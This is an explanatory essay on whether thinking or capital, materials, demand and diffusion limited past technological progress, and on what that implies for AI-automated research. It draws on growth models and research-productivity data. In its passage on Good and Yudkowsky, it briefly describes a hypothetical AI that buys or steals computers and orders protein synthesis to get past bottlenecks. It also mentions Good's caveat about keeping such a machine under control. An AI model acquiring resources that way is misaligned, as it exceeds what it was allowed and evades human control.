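# Did thinking or capital, materials and demand limit past technological progress?

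## What it means for thinking, capital, materials or demand to limit progress

Technological progress is the improvement over time of the machines, materials and methods people use to make and do things. Economists and historians have long disagreed about what sets its pace. Some argue that technology advances as fast as researchers can think, so more or cleverer thinkers would have brought the steam engine and the transistor sooner. Others attribute the delay to the cost of machinery, to materials and components that nobody could yet make, to a lack of paying customers, or to the decades firms took to adopt finished inventions. AI systems now do part of the mental work of research, and people forecasting what happens when they do most of it need a view on what held research back before.

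Much of the disagreement comes from the word "limit". People apply it to different stages of technical change, and they measure limits in ways that can give different results.

### From idea to use

Invention is the conception of a new device or method, up to a first demonstration that it can work. Development makes it reliable and cheap enough to use. Diffusion is its spread among users after its first practical use. Participants in a 1996 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference, whose papers are collected in Fuhrer and Little's *Technology and Growth*, mostly favoured a split along these lines. The gap between the first two stages can be wide. *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, from the newsletter Roots of Progress, gives the examples of early light bulbs that burned out too quickly and early threshing machines that broke down too often. These were interesting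 prototypes, but they did not yet solve anybody's problem.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in his paper for Fuhrer and Little, describes the long gaps between the theory of the laser, its invention and its use in telephony. Albert Einstein worked out the underlying physics in 1916, and engineers built lasers some 45 years later. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first saw no reason to apply for a patent, since light waves had never mattered to telephony. Their view was reasonable at the time, because a laser is no use for telephone calls without glass fibre to carry the light. The fibre of the early 1960s was too crude, so telephone companies could not use lasers for calls until better fibre was available. The first transatlantic fibre cable, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966.

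Demand or capital, rather than thinking, limited other technologies. Concorde flew well but lost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars, so its problem was demand. Dynamos were on sale in the early 1880s, yet only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and the share did not reach three quarters until 1930. Owners had to redesign whole buildings around the new power source, and many preferred to wait until the old plant wore out, so more inventors of dynamos would have done little to speed adoption.

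Rosenberg cites business surveys in which around 80 per cent of spending on research and development went to improving existing products. A claim about what limits "research" is therefore mostly a claim about development, whether or not its author intended that.

### The candidate limits

*Cognitive labour* is the mental work of research and invention, such as forming ideas, designing, calculating, interpreting results and planning. *Capital* means durable equipment, buildings and plant, and the money invested in them. *Material inputs* are the raw materials, energy, specimens and components that a project uses up or builds into its product. A related input is *enabling technology*, an earlier invention that a later one needs in order to work, as the aeroplane needed a light engine.

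*Demand* is what buyers want and can pay for. Economists call the thesis that the size and needs of the market determine how much people invent, and in what direction, *demand-pull*. A narrower idea is *induced innovation*, which is invention aimed at saving whichever input has become expensive. The slow spread of an invention, or slow *diffusion*, can also limit progress. It delays the economic benefit and can delay the next invention, since users find faults and new applications that the inventor never thought of.

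These categories overlap. A computer is capital, but it does sums that clerks once did in their heads, so the same calculation counts as cognitive labour in 1930 and as the service of a machine in 1990. Enabling technologies are harder to classify. The aeroplane needed a light engine, which somebody also had to invent, but this makes thinking the limit only if the engine builders lacked ideas rather than good steel or customers. Demand is ambiguous too, because one way a large market speeds up invention is by making it profitable to employ more people to think. Tracing each limit back to an earlier one does not settle the question, so we need some measure of how much each input mattered.

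### Three tests that can disagree

The *marginal test* measures how much faster progress would go with one per cent more of an input and everything else unchanged. The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. The *unlimited-supply test* measures how much faster progress would go if the input were free and unlimited while the others stayed as scarce as before. The *cost share* is the fraction of total spending that goes to the input. It can stand in for the marginal test because a well-run firm in a competitive market keeps buying each input until the last dollar spent on it brings in as much as the last dollar spent on any other. Under textbook assumptions, the cost share then equals the elasticity.

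A hypothetical laboratory develops battery cells. Its designers produce 100 designs a year, and its workshop can build and test 110. One tested design in ten is an improvement, so the laboratory makes ten improvements a year. The designers cost $600,000 a year, and the workshop, including its equipment and materials, costs $1.4 million.

| Test | Designers (cognitive labour) | Workshop (capital and materials) |
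|---|---|---|
| One per cent more | 1% more improvements | no change |
| Unlimited supply | 10% more improvements | no change |
| Cost share | 30% | 70% |

By the marginal test, thinking is the only limit, because one per cent more design work gives 101 designs and 10.1 improvements, while extra workshop capacity would go unused. By cost share, the workshop looks more than twice as important as thinking. Unlimited design work would add only one improvement a year, because the workshop is full at 110 cells. So it is true that thinking limits this laboratory, but that is almost no guide to what unlimited thinking would bring.

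The example leaves out two ways in which free design work could lead to more improvements. First, the laboratory could use the $600,000 saved on design to expand workshop capacity, which at the old rate would buy about 47 more tests. That makes 157 tests and nearly 16 improvements, a gain of 57 per cent instead of 10. Second, with unlimited thinking the designers might simulate each cell in detail and send only the promising ones to the workshop, rather than just producing more designs. If one test in five then succeeded, the 157 tests would give about 31 improvements, three times the old number. How far thought can replace tests depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output however much there is of the other.

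*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole American economy as a set of tasks in which the weakest links hold back the rest. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk on the work, reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise national output by only about 2 per cent. The laboratory calculation gives much the same figure for any input that takes 2 per cent of spending, because once that input is free, the same budget buys 1/0.98 times as much of everything else, or about 2 per cent more. Jones and Tonetti treat full automation of every task as a separate scenario, so the 2 per cent figure is not a forecast for AI that can do all mental work.

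Cost shares can also understate how much an input limits output, because an input can be cheap while it is plentiful and still be very hard to do without. Oil took a modest share of spending before the 1970s. The usual rule of thumb, Hulten's theorem, is that a small shock to an industry moves total output in proportion to that industry's sales. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) dropped the assumption that the effect is proportional to the size of the shock, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the oil shocks on world output.

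The economist Gene Grossman, a discussant at the Boston conference, doubted that shares explain anything. Suppose car output doubles, the steel going into cars doubles, and steel makes up half of a car's value. An accountant would credit steel with half the growth. Grossman replied, in Fuhrer and Little, that carmakers bought more steel because something else had led them to build more cars. He applied the same reasoning to research, which took only 2 to 3 per cent of output at the time but might drive much more growth if one includes the investment firms make to put new inventions to use. So cost shares, low for research and high for capital, are weak evidence that thinking was unimportant or that capital determined the pace of progress.

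### Who holds what

The classic statement of the view that thinking limits progress is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good assumed, without saying so, that better design ability turns into better machines without long waits for parts, factories or money, and the history of technology bears on that assumption.

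Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took the passage up in *Technological Singularity*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn it into a question with a measurable answer. He asks how much an AI gains by using its mental work to improve its own thinking, and compares this to the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases in a nuclear reaction. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process fizzles. If it leads to slightly more than one, the AI improves steadily, as the world economy has grown, and if it leads to many more, the process explodes. Yudkowsky also considers physical bottlenecks. In his explosive scenario the AI first buys or steals more computers, then emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some with a 72-hour turnaround. His serious argument is that a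 clever enough agent, unlike a pile of uranium, finds ways around obstacles. In terms of the invented laboratory, Yudkowsky bets that thought substitutes well for workshops.

Jacob Schmookler, an economist who counted American patents industry by industry, made the best-known case for demand. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he accepts that every new idea builds on older ones, but argues that a history of ideas alone cannot explain why an invention comes years after the knowledge it needed, or why only some possible inventions ever appear. He looked to expected costs and benefits for an explanation, and in his railway data patenting rose and fell with investment. F. M. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* later repeated the analysis on many more industries and found weaker but still substantial correlations.

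Rosenberg emphasizes what happens after the first success. New technologies start out primitive, and their value depends on long improvement, on complementary inventions that may not exist yet, and on uses that nobody foresaw. Paul David, whose work on electrification Rosenberg draws on, emphasizes adoption. Factory buildings last a long time, and the new technology has to wait until they wear out. Robert Allen, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argues that prices directed technological change. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere.

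Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, comes closest in this group to Good's view. In his comment on Rosenberg in Fuhrer and Little, he argues that need is neither necessary nor sufficient for an invention. Societies have urgently sought technical fixes and failed to find them, and the demand for the Walkman may have followed the product. In a handbook chapter that Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* quotes at length, he traces modern growth to a change in how Europeans studied and handled the physical world in the century before the Industrial Revolution. He argues that only a sustained increase in useful knowledge keeps growth from running into diminishing returns. But Mokyr's useful knowledge covers much more than thinking, since it includes the skill of the craftsmen who could turn a drawing into a working metal device.

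Few of these people think that a single factor limited progress. Schmookler compared the state of society and the state of knowledge to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Mokyr adds that ideas do not enrich a country unless its institutions also change. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) had already argued that people invent for profit, that demand and cost determine the profit, and that scientific knowledge changes the cost. Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem. These writers disagree about how much each factor matters, and above all about how that changes when one input becomes very abundant.

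### Why the AI question needs the harder test

Most historical evidence bears on the marginal test. Historians observe a market growing, a price rising or a country training somewhat more engineers, and from this they can estimate what a little more of one input did while the others stayed near their usual levels. Automating thought would be a much larger change, perhaps a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour at a falling price, and both Good's claim and the replies to it are about that case. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to economists' belief in weak-link bottlenecks.

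History contains a few cases closer to unlimited supply. The clearest is machine calculation, which took arithmetic from costly to almost free within a lifetime. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Calculation is only one part of cognitive labour, though, and AI may take over those decisions too.

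Evidence about small increases in research can put a loose upper limit on the effect of large ones. Suppose that one per cent more researchers brought 0.3 per cent more invention. If each extra researcher adds no more than the one before, ten times as many researchers can raise the rate of invention at most 3.7-fold (1 + 9 × 0.3). The true figure may be far lower. In the battery laboratory, the same rule allows a tenfold gain, but the workshop limits it to 10 per cent. For a thousandfold increase in researchers, the limit is about 300-fold, which rules out almost nothing. The limit also assumes that inventions do not make the next round of thinking more productive, whereas Good proposed that they would.

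## Growth models: how inputs to research combine

Economists model technological progress with a *research production function*, a formula that gives the rate of technical advance from research inputs and existing knowledge. Writing one requires deciding which inputs count and how far one can substitute for another. Historians arguing over whether thinking or capital limited progress make the same decisions, usually without stating them. The formula makes economists' choices easier to see, but they often made those choices for reasons that had little to do with history, such as keeping the algebra solvable.

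### Three ways to write the equation

The usual starting point is Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which treats technology as a stock of designs, or instructions for combining raw materials. Unlike a machine or a skill, a design can serve any number of users at once. In Romer's example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second such factory doubles output without any new design work. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would have produced three times the original storage capacity. Doubling every input therefore more than doubles output.

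Romer's equation for new designs is

new designs per year = δ × H × A

where H is the amount of trained people's time that goes into research, A is the number of designs that already exist, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A shows that technology grows at the rate δ × H. Twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast, permanently. Ordinary labour and capital "do not enter at all". Anyone who took this equation as a description of history would have to conclude that thinking was the only input that ever limited invention.

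Romer did not draw that conclusion. He thought it plausible that research relies more on skill and knowledge than manufacturing does, and he took the difference to an extreme so that he could solve the equations. He also acknowledged that his treatment of A made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He thought evidence would have to settle whether research opportunities are running out, and he saw no sign of it in recent history.

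Markets and the cost of capital still matter in Romer's model because they influence how many people do research. A firm buys a design only if the profit on the machines it makes from it covers the interest on the purchase price. A lower interest rate or a larger market, which Romer measures by the stock of trained people and not by population, makes designs more valuable and draws more people into research. Someone who believes in demand-pull could therefore accept his equation, in which thought is the only input to research, and still hold that demand determines how much research is paid for.

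A year later Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer, in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, set this equation beside a "lab equipment" version, in which research uses people and machines in the same proportions as manufacturing does. If K stands for the physical inputs and L for the people, then for a given variety of machines their version simplifies to

new designs per year = B × K^a × L^(1−a)

where B is a constant and a lies between zero and one. With a = 0.5, twice as many thinkers using the same equipment produce 41 per cent more designs, compared with 100 per cent more in Romer's first equation. The two equations also give opposite answers about trade. In the version with only people and knowledge, countries that start trading goods do not grow faster in the long run unless ideas cross the border too. In the lab-equipment version, trade in machines is enough to raise growth permanently.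 The countries are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about what researchers need is different.

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to a different part of Romer's equation. Jones, who later built the weak-link model of the American economy with Tonetti, pointed out that more researchers ought to mean faster growth, and that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, and productivity growth had not risen. His modified equation, in its usual form, is

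new designs per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ, with φ below one

The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, as rival firms do when they race for the same patent. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps the next discovery. In Romer's model φ is one. If φ is between zero and one, knowledge helps less than proportionally, and if it is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder to make. For technology to grow steadily, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so technology's long-run growth rate is λ/(1−φ) times that of the research workforce. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 1 per cent a year keeps technology growing by 2 per cent a year.

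Under this equation, by contrast, a single doubling of the workforce doubles growth only at first. Growth then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, finds that across models based on ideas, a larger population raises either the growth rate permanently or only the level of income.

Jones's equation fits the post-war record better than Romer's, but like Romer's it has no term for capital (K). Suppose that research staff grew fivefold and their laboratory equipment only threefold. Output per researcher would fall because people were short of equipment, but an economist fitting Jones's equation to the data would find a lower φ and report that ideas had become harder to find. When φ is below one, extra researchers brought less and less, but we can't tell from φ whether they ran short of ideas or of equipment.

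### The ceiling on unlimited thought

Romer's research input and the lab-equipment input are both special cases of a more general formula, which economists call the constant-elasticity function:

R = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here R is the combined research input, which takes the place of L in Jones's equation. K is physical inputs (capital and materials) and L is cognitive labour. Each is a multiple of its starting level, so K, L and R all begin at one. The number a is the initial cost share of K, under the same textbook assumptions that make a cost share equal an elasticity. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r).

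When r is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. When r is 0, the elasticity of substitution is one and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), as in the lab-equipment equation. When r is −1, the elasticity is one half. As r falls towards minus infinity, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, as in the battery laboratory, which needs one test for each design.

If r is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at one, L^r shrinks toward zero, because it is one divided by an ever larger number. Only a is left inside the brackets, so R approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when r = −1. When r = −0.2, the exponent 1/r is −5 and the ceiling is 32. At r = 0 there is no ceiling, because R equals L^(1−a), which grows as long as L does.

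| Cognitive labour, with K fixed and a = 0.5 | R at r = 0 | R at r = −0.2 | R at r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

Most historical evidence falls in the range of the top row, where the three columns are almost the same. An economist who watched a country double its research staff could not tell 1.40 from 1.41. At a thousandfold increase, the middle and left-hand columns differ by a factor of three, and with unlimited thought only one of them has a ceiling.

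Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same criticism of economists' estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and Forethought calls extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude "truly heroic". Published estimates of r, mainly from manufacturing, run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With a = 0.5, these give a ceiling between about 2 and about 100. The ceiling is very sensitive to r when r is near zero. Moving r from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024.

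R also approaches its ceiling more slowly when r is closer to zero. At r = −1, ten times as much thinking brings R to about 90 per cent of its ceiling, so further thinking adds little. At r = −0.2, even a millionfold increase brings R only to about 24, against a ceiling of 32.

A lower cost share for physical inputs raises the ceiling by an amount that depends on r. If K takes a fifth of spending (a = 0.2), the ceiling is 3,125 at r = −0.2 but only 5 at r = −1. A laboratory that spends half its money on equipment and materials has a ceiling of 32 at r = −0.2, more than six times that of a laboratory that spends a fifth at r = −1. The cost share alone is therefore a poor guide to how much unlimited thought could achieve. Historians can sometimes recover cost shares from account books, but they can learn r only from cases in which one input became much more abundant than the other.

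### From research input to growth

The effect on technology depends on φ as well as on how far R can rise. If a = 0.5, r = 0, λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, and cognitive labour rises a thousandfold and stays there, R rises about 32-fold and technology at first grows about 32 times as fast. But the growth rate halves every time A quadruples, so it is back to its old value once A has risen a thousandfold.

Good expected more than a one-off rise, because in his account each better machine is also better at designing machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when growth would keep speeding up by adding up all the ways a one per cent improvement in technology increases the flow of further improvements. If the total increase is more than one per cent, growth speeds up even when outside inputs stay constant, which they call self-sustaining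 acceleration. If it is exactly one per cent, growth is steady, and if it is less, growth fizzles out. They point out that the explosion Good thought certain may not happen if returns diminish or an input becomes a bottleneck.

Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose that φ = 0.6, that λ = 1, and that cognitive labour grows at the same rate as technology because machines do the thinking. Existing knowledge contributes 0.6 to the total. The extra thinking contributes the elasticity of R with respect to L, which starts at 0.5 when a = 0.5. The total therefore starts at 1.1, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

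At r = 0 the elasticity stays at 0.5 and the acceleration continues. At r = −0.2 the elasticity shrinks as cognitive labour becomes abundant, and the total drops below one when cognitive labour reaches about eight times its starting level. At r = −1 the total drops below one at one and a half times the starting level. Progress would speed up in the early months in all three cases, so early observations would do little to show which case applied.

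### When ideas outrun the capacity to test them

Jones's φ describes how old knowledge affects new research without explaining why. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, suggested a mechanism in which new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new varieties by crossing existing plants. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make nearly half a million, so a society with many ideas soon has far more possible combinations than it can examine. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

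This is only partly evidence against thinking as the limit, because processing an idea includes the mental work of deciding which combinations deserve a trial, as well as building and testing them. More thought would relieve the bottleneck if good judgement could reject all but the best few of half a million pairs, but if only a trial can show whether a pair is good, building and testing are the limit. Which of these is right varies by field, and the question is another form of the one about r.

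Charles Jones returned to the idea in a later paper, *Recipes and Economic Growth*, which he summarises in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. He treats each new idea as a random draw, with outstanding ones extremely rare. The best idea found so far then improves slowly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the number of draws. Growth can still be exponential if the number of draws rises as fast as the number of possible combinations, but a combination counts as a draw only once somebody has tried it.

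In his lecture *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones describes GNoME, an AI system from DeepMind that learned from the known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. He compares research to walking along a corridor of closed doors, and says that GNoME put labels on many of them. A researcher still has to go in to find out whether the material is useful, and choosing a door is often only the start of a project.

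### Tasks that machines cannot take over

So far L has been a single quantity, although machines have always taken over research one piece at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide the production of goods and ideas into many tasks, which machines gradually take over. They regard AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, which has included electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors.

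If a project has ten one-month stages done in sequence and machines make five of them instantaneous, the project takes five months and the team finishes twice as many projects a year. With nine instantaneous stages, it finishes ten times as many. This is Amdahl's law in computer science, and it corresponds to r = −1 in the formula above. The maximum speedup is one divided by the slow stages' share of the original time. Automating each of the early stages adds little, but automating the last one removes the limit.

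Similarly, tasks that machines do well become cheap, so the economy spends a shrinking share of its income on them and a growing share on tasks that are still slow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied activities such as live music in which productivity hardly rises. Growth then depends mainly on what is essential and hard to improve, as Jones puts it in his summary of the 2017 paper. In this model, growth can stay steady under constant automation, because the gain from each newly automated task offsets the shrinking weight of those automated earlier. Two centuries of steady growth therefore do not show that machines did little for progress, or what would happen if machines took over every task.

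Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this approach to a single laboratory or field with a fixed research budget. People do some research tasks and machines do the others, where machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three numbers determine the outcome: the share of tasks that machines can do, how good the machines are at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, which he calls θ and which plays the same role as r.

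For a small improvement in the machines, progress speeds up in proportion to their share of spending. He puts that share at about a third, since American and OECD figures show that about two thirds of research spending goes on labour. For large improvements he sets θ at −1, which gives these upper limits:

| What AI becomes able to do | Rise in the rate of progress, at most |
|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks, infinitely well | 1.44 times |
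| All existing machine tasks, infinitely well | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of the tasks people now do | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of the tasks people now do | 225 times |

Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to do about half of what human researchers now do, however capable it is.

His limits are higher than the ceiling formula's because he holds the budget fixed, while the formula holds the amount of the scarce input fixed. In the second row, people are the scarce input and account for two thirds of spending, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1.5. If the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the third of its budget that went to them on people. It can then hire 1.5 times as many, which raises the limit to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The battery laboratory shifted its spending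 in the same way when it moved its design budget to the workshop.

The historical argument concerns the opposite case, in which thinking becomes free and physical inputs stay the same. With a third of spending on physical inputs and θ at −1, Jones's method gives a threefold rise in progress if the quantity of those inputs is fixed. The rise is ninefold if the laboratory spends all the saved wages on equipment and materials and can buy three times as much at the old prices. One laboratory could reasonably expect to do that, but if every laboratory tried at once, instrument makers would probably fall behind and prices would rise, so the cost of capital would limit progress. Jones notes that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy, which makes fixed prices a reasonable first assumption, and that a much wider effect of AI would need a different model.

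The value θ = −1 is somewhat doubtful. It comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ across hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about −1 in the typical one. As Jones acknowledges, they measured how results changed with the people on a project. Using their estimate here assumes that a slow laboratory holds back a fast thinker about as much as a weak colleague holds back a strong one. That may be roughly right, but there is no obvious reason for the two effects to match. Jones also argues that enormous gains in computing did not bring comparable gains in economics, which supports a low θ but does not determine its value.

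### What the algebra leaves open

In this model, if r is below zero and physical inputs are fixed, research output cannot rise past a ceiling, however much thinking is added. Anyone who predicts an unlimited rise in research must therefore reject one of these two conditions, but the model does not determine which. It also does not establish whether r stays the same when thinking becomes a thousand times more abundant, although every ceiling above assumes that it does.

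Forethought gives reasons to expect r to rise. Estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution than estimates over a year or so. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people first use an abundant input in old production methods, then invent new methods that make better use of it. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. Research may also have several routes to the same result, so a laboratory short of equipment can take the one that needs least. Forethought adds that the usual estimates measure the effect of more workers, and so leave out any gain from smarter or faster ones.

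That is believable for software, where reorganising the work mostly means writing different programs. It is much less believable where new methods need new buildings, as electric power did in American factories. Thinking limits the speed of reorganisation in software, and capital limits it where new buildings are needed, so the argument for a higher r depends partly on the answer to the question it is supposed to settle.

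The models also include very little about demand and almost nothing about diffusion. Demand can affect how many researchers firms hire, as in Romer's model, but it does not appear in the formula for R. A new design adds to A from the day it exists, and in Romer's model every manufacturer can rent the new machine at once. By that measure, the dynamo would have made its full contribution in the early 1880s, decades before most American factories ran on electric power.

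## National statistics: capital, research effort and the spread of new machines

Growth models derive technological progress from the inputs to research. Economists who use national statistics instead infer it from the growth in a country's output. They subtract the growth that its extra machines can explain and attribute some or all of the rest to technology. This method estimates the contributions of capital and ideas, but economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether to count a better machine as a contribution of capital or of ideas.

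### Growth accounting and the residual

Growth accounting splits the growth of output per hour into two parts. One comes from capital deepening, which is a rise in the amount of capital per worker. The remainder is total factor productivity, also called the residual. Capital's part is the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of national income, since under textbook assumptions that share equals its elasticity. Suppose output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year, capital per hour grows by 3 per cent, and capital earns a third of national income:

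2% − (1/3 × 3%) = 1%

Capital deepening then explains one point of growth, and the other point is residual.

Robert Solow made this calculation for the United States from 1909 to 1949 in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). According to Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, output per worker more than doubled over the period while capital per worker rose only about 30 per cent. With a capital share of a third, that much extra capital raises output per worker by about 9 per cent (1.3^(1/3) ≈ 1.09). Solow credited roughly seven eighths of the growth to technical change.

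Moses Abramovitz reached a similar result a year earlier and was more cautious about it. According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012), his estimate left more than 85 per cent of the rise in income per head unexplained. He called this residual "a measure of our ignorance". The residual includes new technology, but also better education, better organisation, economies of scale and errors in measuring output and inputs. Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for anything that let the same inputs produce more. The residual is therefore an upper limit on what new technology added directly to output, and cognitive labour in research produced only some of that technology.

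### Technical change inside new machines

The split also depends on how statisticians count machines. Suppose a mill buys a $1,000 loom that weaves 3 per cent more cloth than last year's model, which cost the same. Statisticians who measure capital in dollars record no increase in capital, so all the extra cloth goes into the residual. Those who measure it by weaving capacity record 3 per cent more capital and credit it with part of the gain.

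Economists call an improvement of this kind embodied technical change, because a firm gets it only by buying the new machine. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell (1997) estimated its contribution to growth in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*. They used equipment prices adjusted for quality, which had fallen by more than 3 per cent a year relative to the price of consumer goods, while firms bought more and more equipment. In their model, improvements in making equipment account for about 60 per cent of the growth in American output per hour from 1954 to 1990, and improvements that raised the productivity of all inputs alike account for the rest.

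The 60 per cent figure is sensitive to the price adjustments, which depend on judging how much better a 1990 machine is than a 1954 one. Charles Hulten estimated in 1992 that better machines accounted for about a fifth of the residual in manufacturing. Even this lower figure means that some of what Solow counted as technical change reached the economy only because firms paid for equipment.

The statistics also depend on how inventors earn money. Rosenberg and Stern explain that an idea a firm patents and sells inside an expensive machine appears as a larger capital stock, while the same idea appears as technical change if it spreads free of charge. The measured split between capital and technical change therefore depends partly on patent law, which is a problem for anyone using it to judge whether thinking or capital limited progress.

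### Shares of growth are not effects

The large residual is also mostly a twentieth-century result. In the nineteenth century, American growth came mainly with rising capital per worker, and the residual was small. Paul David's *Invention and Accumulation in America's Economic Growth* (1977) links this accumulation to invention, although the accounts seem to make saving the cause of growth. The new methods used a lot of machinery per worker, so they raised the demand for capital and kept its return from collapsing as the stock grew. The inventions gave Americans more reason to save, and their savings helped the inventions spread.

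A numerical example from Solow's growth model illustrates the same point. If output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 2 per cent a year and capital earns a third of income, growth accounting attributes 0.67 percentage points of the growth to capital deepening and 1.33 to technology. But if technology stopped improving, each additional machine per worker would add less output than the one before, investment would eventually only replace worn-out equipment, and growth would stop. All 2 points therefore depend on technology. If technology kept improving but capital per hour stayed fixed, growth would fall to 1.33 per cent a year.

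Neither experiment involves more researchers. An accounting share does not measure how much faster technology would have advanced with one per cent more engineers in 1920, or one per cent more laboratory equipment. To estimate that, economists need to compare places or periods that differed in one input and little else, which a single national series does not allow. Under some assumptions, such a series can still show whether research became more or less effective.

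### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, rely on one equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing total research spending, including equipment and materials, by the wage of a skilled worker. Clancy's review of the debate, which has the same title, gives an example. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. By this measure it has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money went on equipment, it employed only 500.

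Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

For crops, the result depends more on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues find that research on corn grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 if only work on better seed is counted, and about fivefold on a broader definition, with no matching rise in the growth of yields. Clancy describes American agricultural research as a whole as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year over that period, so annual growth fell from 1.5 per cent at the start, when the yield was 100 bushels, to 1 per cent at the end, when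 it was 150.

Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in medicine, where each year of life saved took more and more research effort, whether measured by clinical trials or scientific articles. For the American economy as a whole since the 1930s, they find that effective researchers rose 23-fold while research productivity fell about 41-fold. The fall was larger than the rise because productivity growth also slowed.

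Critics have disputed the benchmark more than the data. Corn breeders added as many bushels a year in 2008 as in 1980, so one could accept all the figures and still say that ideas were as easy to find as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the draft, asks why constant percentage growth should be the standard at all. Bloom and colleagues use it because, in growth models such as Romer's, income grows at a steady percentage only if a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady percentage too.

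Another objection, which Clancy attributes to Guzey and Rischel, is that most progress comes from new kinds of technology. Horse breeders may well have run into diminishing returns, but cars replaced horses. The medical figures partly answer this objection, because they cover successive new kinds of treatment, from antibiotics to gene therapy, and the cost of a year of life still rose. Figures for firms' sales and market value, which do not depend on any one technology, also count against it. National productivity is weaker evidence because, as Clancy notes, part of its slowdown since 2000 may come from spending shifting towards services and people moving around the country less, neither of which has much to do with research.

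### Harder ideas or a missing input

If research productivity did fall as much as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the most direct explanation is that ideas became harder to find. The easy improvements came first, and each further one takes more thought. Crawford describes this change in chipmaking. Early engineers worked on mechanising manual steps and improving the optics at a scale of 10 microns. Engineers now use extreme ultraviolet light to draw features measured in nanometres, a scale at which individual atoms spoil the edges and electrons leak through the circuits.

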